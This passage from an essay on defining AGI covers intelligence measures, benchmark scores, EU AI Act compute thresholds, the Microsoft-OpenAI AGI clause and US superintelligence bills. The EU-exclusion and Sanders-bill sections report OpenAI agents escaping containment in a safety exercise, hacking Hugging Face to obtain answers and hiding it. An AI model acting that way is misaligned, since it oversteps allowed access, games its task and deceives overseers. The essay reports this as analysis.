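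With the weights reversed, the generalist wins easily. The weights can be reversed because complexity depends on the *reference machine*, the computer or programming language used to write the programs. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the shortest description of chess is a single word. Changing the machine alters $K$ by at most the length of a program that translates between the two machines, so Legg and Hutter describe $K$ as nearly independent of the choice. But adding just two bits to $K$ reduces a weight of 0.5 to 0.125, and a translation program is normally much longer than two bits.

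Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents scored higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the machine was simple. Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect could be. It describes an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward for ever and the other brings nothing. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has such a short description that it carries 99.9 per cent of the weight in the score. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action in that environment.

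In their main construction, Leike and Hutter pick any strategy a computer could follow and describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to it. Once the agent departs from the strategy, all rewards stop permanently. If this environment has most of the weight, the chosen strategy scores close to the maximum, even if the strategy is to do nothing. AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, can score close to the minimum if someone builds it for one machine and tests it on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Legg and Hutter had called objective in 2007, is "entirely subjective".

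One could reply that nobody would choose such a machine in good faith, and Leike and Hutter agree that their examples are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of standard. Another proposal ranks machines by how easily they can imitate one another, but the calculation never reaches a stable answer. The order of the very simple agents that Legg and Hutter considered didn't change much between ordinary machines. The measure may therefore be reasonable in practice for clear cases, but there is no proof that it orders close ones correctly.

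*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments, but it also rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. One reason for doubt is that the razor is a rule for guessing which world one is in, which doesn't imply that success in a simple world should count for more. Running a hospital takes much longer to describe than guessing coin tosses, but few people would say that it therefore reveals less about general intelligence.

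The measure is also hard to apply in practice because no program can compute $K$ exactly. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents in randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and called building such a test "not straightforward".

### A measure that presupposes an agent

Universal intelligence applies only to something that acts to earn a reward. Legg and Hutter considered intelligence without a goal but set it aside because nobody could observe it and it would make no practical difference. A system that only answers questions, like the proposed Scientist AI, can still get a score if testers treat each answer as an action and reward the correct ones. But the agent in the formula chooses every action itself, and nothing in the formula represents a person's permission. Two copies of the same program,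 one free to act and one locked in a laboratory, have the same $\Upsilon$.

Adaptability, by contrast, is built into the score. An agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in, so it has to learn from its rewards, and an agent that learns faster collects more of them. Systems with a high $\Upsilon$ therefore adapt well by definition, and observing that they do would not be a discovery. Legg and Hutter thought adaptability was one of the most important differences between people and the AI of their time. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

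### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

The second attempt, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of test results by looking for tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. For example, people with a large vocabulary usually know a lot of facts, so the theory puts vocabulary and factual knowledge under one broad ability. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities in the middle and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

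One standard list has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory abilities, including smell, touch and movement, and based their ten domains on the rest. Each domain is worth ten percentage points, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
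|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film shown last weekend | 0 | 0 |
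| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has turned | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

An early version of the paper scored GPT-5 at 58 per cent. A one-point difference means very little, because the definition is a set of task descriptions that people grade by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders' totals to differ somewhat.

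The table shows a *jagged profile*, a pattern of abilities far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but none for storing new long-term memories, a gap the paper describes as perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI. Users of such a system have to explain the same background in every conversation.

These scores are also some of the best evidence on whether adaptability grows with generality. Eleven of the 100 points depend most directly on learning from experience. Ten are for long-term memory storage, and one is for a card-sorting test in which the system must work out a hidden rule after being told only whether each attempt was right. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got none of these points, although GPT-5's total was more than twice as high, so breadth increased a great deal without any gain in this kind of learning.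 A defender of the continuum could point to the tests of induction, which require inferring a pattern from examples. GPT-5 got two of the four points there, and GPT-4 got none. That is arguably learning within a session, but the table shows no lasting learning.

Autonomy and influence earn no points. Planning earns one, but a system could score 100 per cent while acting only when a person asked. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, objects that this one does not specify whether performance on request is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues also name some more active or dangerous kinds of AI, including self-sustaining AI, which could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself, and cyberwarfare AI, which could attack power grids. They say such systems could arrive before or after AGI, so on their account a system could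 have enormous influence without being fully general.

### What an average hides

Adding up the ten scores lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. *A Definition of AGI* itself warns about this, giving the example of a system that scores 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage. Such a system would have a kind of amnesia that the total would not show.

The *geometric mean* reveals the gap. It is calculated by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root. A system that scores 100 per cent in nine domains and zero in the tenth has an ordinary average of 90 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. A system that scores 80 per cent in every domain gets 80 per cent on both. The two averages therefore rank these systems in opposite orders, and the right choice depends on whether other abilities can make up for the missing one. A waiter who is bad at arithmetic can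 use the till, but one who forgets every order on the way to the kitchen can't make up for it by adding faster.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that severe weaknesses usually can't be offset and proposes a score that takes this into account. It uses a family of averages,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the scores in the $n$ domains and $p$ controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati's final score is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1.

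| Model | Ordinary average | $p = 0.5$ | Geometric mean | $p = -0.5$ | Harmonic mean | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 drops from more than half of the way to AGI to about a quarter, without any change in its performance. (The 58 comes from the early version of the scores.)

The table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16, although one of its scores is zero, which should make the mean zero. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation stable. That number is arbitrary, and one a thousand times larger would have raised the mean to about 31. The final score of 24 is less sensitive to this number, but it depends on the range of $p$. GPT-5 scores close to zero over most of the range below $p = 0$, so extending the range further down would lower the final score.

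Fourati supports the lower figure by comparing it with scores on difficult reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 to 18 per cent on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, and these scores are closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other. A comparison with school mathematics, where GPT-5 has full marks, would have favoured the higher figure.

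The method is more useful for showing which improvements matter. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 30 per cent and nothing else changed, its ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60 and its geometric mean from 0 to about 54.

The zero score for memory storage is debatable. Developers work around the gap by giving the model long documents to read at the start of each task, or by connecting it to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that the workarounds give a false impression of generality, and that loading everything into the prompt fails on work that takes days or weeks. But many agents now save notes to files and open them again much later. A grader would probably give such an agent some points for remembering a shopping list or a formatting rule, but would give none to the model alone. *A Definition of AGI*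 leaves open which of the two to test, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* lists the treatment of memory among the choices left to each evaluator. The choice can matter a great deal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

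### The missing scores for 2026

The *A Definition of AGI* website shows scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still used the original paper's scores. GPT-5 is more than a year old and newer models are much more capable, so its score of 57 per cent is a poor guide to the level of today's best systems.

Results on other tests suggest that the newer models' abilities are still uneven. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, collects several for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. It scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks, but only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office procedures.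 The article's explanation is that Astra does best where the rules are clear and someone can check the answer.

This is plausible, but part of the difference could come from the tests, since 41 per cent on a very hard benchmark can be a better result than 97 per cent on a very easy one. Measuring how jagged Astra is requires knowing how people do on each test, which is why the jaggedness index that Morris, Altman and colleagues propose starts from human averages.

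### Model X and Model Y

Psychology doesn't dictate equal weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, meaning perception and movement, because having a body is so central to human thought:

$$G = 0.5\,\bar g_{\text{cognitive}} + 0.5\,g_{\text{sensorimotor}}$$

A system with no sensorimotor ability could not score above 50 per cent on this measure, however well it reasoned. If GPT-5's 57 per cent were its cognitive score and it scored zero on the sensorimotor half, its total would be about 29 per cent. Scores based on one theory of human intelligence can therefore be 57, 24 or 29 per cent for the same model, each defensible.

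Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this problem has no solution. They ask readers to imagine an elaborate formula, "Model X", that sorts all mental tasks into types, weights them and gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a "Model Y" that is about equally plausible and gives a very different number. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and say that it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. This is very close to Legg and Hutter's verbal definition, but they reject the sum because nothing determines how to divide up goals and environments, or how much each one should count.

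They argue that people tend not to notice the problem because the usual lists contain things that people do well. We learn languages easily, so we give language a lot of weight. A list made by dolphins might include echolocation, which humans do very badly. Humans also succeed in only a small range of environments, and nearly all our plans would fail on the sea floor or in interstellar space.

The objection is especially strong against tests borrowed from psychology. An IQ test takes about an hour and covers only a few kinds of puzzle, but it may indicate a person's broader abilities because people who do well on those puzzles tend to do well at other things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this correlation is a fact about one species. GPT-5, for example, did well at reasoning but scored zero on memory storage, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. The ten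 domains may therefore describe human abilities well without being the natural divisions of a machine's abilities.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" if it resembles ours and "strange" if it combines abilities and failures in patterns we don't expect. For example, an image classifier may recognise thousands of objects and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They reject the claim, sometimes made by critics, that such a mistake proves the system understands nothing. People fall for optical illusions, they point out, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, one excellent result can't prove that a system is generally intelligent.

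That seems right about intelligence, but less so about autonomy. When a system works unsupervised, its worst failures can matter more than its average ability, as KataGo's losses to a much weaker opponent showed. Uneven ability is therefore a reason to grant a system autonomy one task at a time, even if its overall score is high.

The objection also changes what to expect from AI progress. If intelligence could be measured on a single scale, a system that started below human level would have to pass through human level to get above it. If no such scale exists, a system could be far better than people at most things and still worse at a few for decades, and there might never be a point at which it became human-level. The philosopher Susan Schneider, on whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build, warns that people who expect a humanlike stage first could be caught off guard.

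### Where the weights don't matter

Chilson and Schwitzgebel recommend giving up the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, which goes further than their argument requires. They accept that chess programs and driverless cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If Model X, Model Y and every other reasonable model give the same result for a comparison, it doesn't matter that the choice among them is arbitrary.

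In some cases one can be certain that they agree. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains and higher in seven. In symbols, if $s_i \geq t_i$ for every domain $i$, then

$$\sum_i w_i s_i \;\geq\; \sum_i w_i t_i$$

for any weights $w_i$ that aren't negative. No one could find a set of weights that put GPT-4 ahead, although the size of the gap would vary. The weights start to matter when each system is better at something. This is the normal situation when one compares an AI with a person, and it is why arguments about whether a model has reached human level are so hard to settle. Successive models from one company are usually much easier to put in order.

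A rough index can work for the same reason. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It treats each model as having one ability $C$ and each benchmark as having a difficulty $D$ and a steepness $a$, and looks for the values that best fit

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get about half the marks. This shared scale allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks, including old models never tested on the newest ones.

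The index fixes GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1 that November, GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6 in March 2026 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June, a rise of about 12 points in ten months. The estimates are too uncertain to rank models with close scores. Fable 5's range starts at 159.3 and GPT-5.5 Pro's runs from 159.0 to 164.9, so the two overlap. But Fable 5's range lies entirely above that of GPT-5.2 Pro, which held the record six months earlier.

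Defenders of such an index don't have to believe that it measures a real thing called general intelligence. A consumer price index depends on which goods are in the basket, and no basket is uniquely correct, but the index still shows whether living costs are rising. The parts of an index do need to rise and fall together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves write that a single scale loses information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated. Researchers can measure how strong the correlations are. *A Definition of AGI* cites two studies which found that many abilities of AI systems rise closely with the amount of computing used to train them. As long as that holds, one number can predict a fair amount about how a new language model will do on a test it hasn't taken.

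The correlations hold among systems built in similar ways and may not extend to others. AlphaFold and a Waymo car can't take most of the tests, so the index excludes them and can't cover the whole path from narrow to general AI. It also mixes generality with performance. A model that improved only at mathematics and programming, without gaining any new abilities, would still rise on the index if enough of the benchmarks tested those subjects. Researchers could use the index to help check whether people give more autonomy to more capable language models, but not whether they do so because of the models' breadth.

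## Definitions with legal force: the EU AI Act, the Microsoft-OpenAI agreement and US proposals

Epoch AI can publish a range for each model and leave readers to interpret it, but a regulator has to decide whether a particular model falls under a rule, and companies that sign a contract have to know when a payment stops. Lawmakers and company lawyers have therefore set cutoffs on a continuum that researchers still argue about. Most of these cutoffs are based on something other than generality, because generality is hard to measure.

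### What counts as an AI system in Europe

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets standards for economic policy, revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. Under the new definition, an AI system is machine-based, has explicit or implicit objectives, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and can influence physical or virtual environments. The OECD adds that systems vary in their autonomy and in their "adaptiveness after deployment".

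The European Union copied the OECD's definition almost word for word into its AI Act, which became law in 2024. The main change was to move autonomy and adaptiveness into the body of the definition, so that an AI system operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness". According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers stayed so close to the OECD text because they wanted legal certainty and a definition that other countries would accept.

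The definition refers to autonomy, adaptability and influence, the three properties that supposedly grow with generality, but not to generality itself. It covers narrow systems as well as chatbots. The OECD lists speech recognition and computer vision among its typical applications. A spam filter that learned from examples would also qualify, because it infers from an email's wording whether to hide it, without anyone approving each decision.

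The definition also requires very little autonomy. Under guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in February 2025, the autonomy condition excludes only systems that depend entirely on manual control. The word "may" in the definition makes adaptation optional.

The word "infers" excludes much more. The preamble leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with a hand-written formula. Deep Blue, the standard example of narrow AI, worked in much the same way, so it might not be an AI system under EU law. Knight Capital's trading program, which followed fixed rules, almost certainly wouldn't be one.

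One can therefore criticise the definition for covering a lot of harmless software and for missing some that is dangerous. The breadth matters less than it seems, because most of the Act's duties depend on what people use a system for. Many duties apply to a program that screens job applications, but almost none apply to a spam filter. Other laws can deal with fixed-rule software, as American securities regulation did in Knight's case.

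### From "significant generality" to a number

The Act addresses generality through another term, "general-purpose AI model". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, explains that such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't compare the model with people or specify how many tasks count as a wide range.

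The Commission added a numerical test in July 2025. Under its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. For an ordinary language model, a good estimate of the total is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The table applies the formula to GPT-3 and to two versions of Llama, the Meta model whose weights anyone can download.

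| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | $3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | $6 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | $4 \times 10^{25}$ |

GPT-3 would count as a general-purpose model under the EU's definition, although it was unreliable even at three-digit addition. A model can therefore meet the definition and still be very far from AGI.

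The guideline also requires a certain kind of output because computation alone doesn't measure breadth. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, yet Epoch AI estimates that its training also took more than $10^{23}$ operations. The Commission's guidelines exclude a chess-playing model even if its training took $10^{24}$ operations, and they exclude a model that only transcribes speech, although transcripts are language. The computation threshold is therefore a first filter, and someone still has to judge whether the model's tasks are varied enough.

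The EU AI Act imposes heavier duties above a higher threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The provider must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Under the Act, high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this standard depends on other models, a model could meet it in 2024 and fall below it two years later without changing. The threshold for the number of operations stays fixed unless the Commission amends it. *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that the Commission can do so without a new act of parliament. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold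 can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

### What training computation leaves out

Training computation has practical advantages as a legal test. A developer can calculate it before training begins and so know which duties will apply, and two experts with the same records should get similar answers. It is also a reasonable guide to ability among models built in similar ways, and the Act's preamble treats it as an approximation of what a model can do.

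It is a rough approximation, however. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about six times as much computation as training the 70B version, which puts the two models on opposite sides of the $10^{25}$ line. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Meta reported scores of 88.6 per cent for the larger model and 86.0 per cent for the smaller. That is a small difference on which to base a change in legal status, although one test doesn't prove that the models are equally capable.

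Better training methods will also lower the computation that a given ability requires. If the requirement halves every year, a model as good as one that needed $10^{25}$ operations in 2024 would need only $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ in 2026 and would fall below the threshold. The total also excludes the computation a model uses while it answers, though a model often does better when it reasons for longer before replying.

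Training computation doesn't account for the scaffold, which is the omission that matters most for autonomy. A chatbot and an agent built on the same weights have the same training computation, and the figure doesn't change if the owner connects the agent to a bank account and stops requiring approval for its actions.

### Autonomy, tools and reach in Annex XIII

Lawmakers foresaw part of this problem. According to the preamble to the EU AI Act, the Commission may designate a model individually if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those the threshold is meant to catch. The Commission makes an overall assessment using the criteria in the Act's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models*.

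| What the Commission considers | Property it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| Parameters, training data, computation | None directly |
| Types of input and output | Generality |
| Number of tasks without additional training | Generality |
| Results on benchmarks | Performance |
| Ability to learn new, distinct tasks | Adaptability |
| Level of autonomy | Autonomy |
| Tools the model has access to | Environmental influence |
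| Reach in the EU market, number of users | Environmental influence |

Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The annex lists reach as a separate criterion but groups the number of tasks a model can perform, its adaptability, its autonomy and the tools it can access under a single criterion on benchmarks and evaluations. This grouping suggests that the drafters saw those four factors mainly as evidence of capability.

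Still, they named each one, though counting a model's tasks would have been enough if autonomy, adaptability and influence always rose with generality. This is only weak evidence against the continuum, since lawyers often list overlapping criteria to be safe. But the list lets the Commission treat two equally broad models differently. Its AI Act Service Desk, which answers questions about the law, advises that a model's level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designating it. The provider of a model of middling ability could therefore face the heavier duties because of how much the model does by itself.

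This will be awkward to apply because the annex refers to the autonomy and tools of a *model*, whereas an agent gets both largely from the software around it. One company might release a model with no tools, and a customer might then connect it to a payment system. The duties for systemic risk fall on the model's provider, who may not know what the customer has built. The annex also assigns no weights to its criteria, so two officials could look at the same evidence and reach different conclusions, much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect. The drafters accepted this in exchange for flexibility.

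The IAPP guide notes that the Act's definition also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This spares laboratories from regulatory duties for every experiment, but a model can affect the outside world before it reaches the market. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. It is debatable whether the exclusion would cover such a case.

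### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The EU never had to decide what AGI is. Microsoft and OpenAI did, because for several years their partnership depended on the term.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and later added much more, in return for rights to OpenAI's technology. In describing its structure, OpenAI said that these rights covered only pre-AGI technology, and that its non-profit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the definition in its Charter. OpenAI presented this as one way it put its mission to benefit humanity ahead of investors' returns.

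Microsoft had reason to dislike the arrangement, because OpenAI stood to regain control of its best technology once its own board declared AGI. The Charter's definition gave Microsoft little protection, since people can disagree for years about whether a system outperforms humans at "most" economically valuable work.

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. This test makes sense for an investor because profits are easier to estimate than intelligence is to assess, and because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay what it owed.

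This is a poor definition of AGI, though. A narrow system could pass by discovering a series of very profitable drugs, and a system that matched people at every mental task could fail if competitors offered something similar and drove the price down. OpenAI was making large losses when the report appeared, so under this test AGI was years away almost regardless of what its models could do. The test measured a form of economic influence, and its result depended on prices and competition as much as on the technology.

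In October 2025, the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This dealt with the conflict of interest but did not settle the definition, because the companies' announcement gave no standard for the panel to apply.

The companies also reduced how much depended on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its share of OpenAI's revenue and the exclusivity of its rights would last until the panel confirmed AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, limits on computation would apply, set well above the scale of the leading models of the time. The companies,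 like the EU, used computation where they needed an enforceable number.

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later they announced a new agreement, under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total cap. Willison (2026), a software developer who compared the two statements on his blog, took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft for its customers, read it the same way, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that the clause was gone.

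(Accounts of the old clause differ. heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* describes it as Microsoft's right to end the agreement once AGI arrived. OpenAI's earlier description was nearly the reverse, a limit on what Microsoft could use.)

OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* attributes the new agreement to the need for simplicity, flexibility and predictability. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider.

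In seven years the test had changed from a board's judgement to a profit figure, then to a panel, and finally to calendar dates. When people announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, no payment between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on whether they were right. The companies had a great deal of money at stake and good reason to find a workable definition, but they chose to do without one. This doesn't show that AGI can't be defined, because they also had ordinary commercial reasons to renegotiate, including Amazon's plan to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

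### A ban on superintelligence and its precursors

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to attach much harsher consequences to a definition. In September 2026 they introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. It has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their plan, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which it compares with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

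One of the two definitions of superintelligence in the sponsors' summary covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call a system that only matches people AGI, not superintelligence. When the bill appeared three weeks later, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report, described the standard as exceeding human cognitive ability. The difference could decide whether it is a crime to build a system that matches human ability but doesn't exceed it.

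The sponsors' other definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It does not require any particular breadth of ability, which fits the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that some very dangerous systems could arrive before AGI.

The bill also bans what it calls precursors. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, a precursor characteristic is any that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed any of the six, even inside a company.

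A precursor is therefore a single ability, which a narrow system could have. A program that could only break into computers might be illegal. Having the ability is enough, whatever people allow the system to do. The EU's criteria include tools and users, but under this definition a dangerous model would be illegal even if it were locked in a laboratory.

The sponsors' reasons explain this approach. In the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, they say they want to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control". They also cite the attack on Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out before any company had decided to release them to hack anyone. Because the sponsors fear that a system will escape, they have little reason to rely on its permissions.

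Reason mainly objects that the bill would outlaw systems that companies already have. The bill's sponsors wrote that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The article adds that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (AI that repeatedly designs better AI) once and doesn't define it, although Casar has since called for a ban on it. It also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

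The objection to "could lead to" is a good one, because better reasoning, longer memory and more reliable programming could all lead to superintelligence. Without a list, the phrase would cover most progress in AI. The list limits it, but a court would still have wide discretion in interpreting "greatly accelerate". Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's use in research. Whether a doubling is "greatly" faster is debatable, as the article concedes.

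It is less clear that covering current systems is a mistake. The bill's sponsors want to pause advanced AI now and may have chosen the traits for that reason. If so, the problem is the title, because voters are unlikely to realize from the word "superintelligence" that the ban could include models already in use.

Another Senate bill, S. 2938, defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, according to a summary on Congress Docket, a site that tracks legislation. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance. If both are necessary, a superhuman version of Bengio's Scientist AI, which would only answer questions, would not be a superintelligence under S. 2938, but it would be under the Sanders and Casar summary, where broad ability is enough. Whether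 a laboratory could legally keep the machine would then depend on whether the law treats autonomy as part of general intelligence.

### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

Six days after the Associated Press reported on the bill, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that uses the word differently. The order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI".

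Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the order defines Super Intelligence by reference to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for a chapter on national AI policy describe AI as a machine-based system that, for objectives people have set, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". This closely resembles the OECD's wording before the 2023 revision. The U.S. definition mentions influence but sets no minimum for generality, autonomy or performance, so the order's term is not limited to very capable systems and could cover a spam filter.

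Trump says the new name is more accurate. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, written for Newsweek, Giella (2026) reports that he said in December, "It's not artificial, it's super". Some agencies were still writing "AI" then. The order sets no date for the change and doesn't require anyone to alter older documents.

In *AI by any other name?*, a lawyer's analysis for the IAPP, Dickey says the order creates a terminology problem for organisations that have to comply with AI rules, because it changes the name but not the legal definitions. A company might find one word in a federal notice and another in the statute behind it, with the same meaning. The Sanders and Casar bill and a federal programme can also now use nearly the same word for very different things. Giella mentions a White House competition for children to explore "super intelligence",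 while the bill would make building superintelligence punishable by prison.

A court would apply whatever definition a statute contained, so the clash is likely to confuse readers more than judges. That could change if Congress adopts a new definition. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft one, so it was due on 28 November. A narrow definition would restore the usual meaning of "super intelligence", which is intelligence beyond the best human minds. If the draft repeats the current definition of AI, American law will use "Super Intelligence" for every point on the continuum, and lawmakers will need another term for its far end.

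## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI had arrived

When OpenAI's president presented GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters that "the AGI era" had begun. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, and three days later the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train it, wrote that AGI had arrived. The claims no longer affected OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but they are a useful case because people who disagreed about AGI were looking at the same model and mostly the same results.

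### The September claims and the definitions behind them

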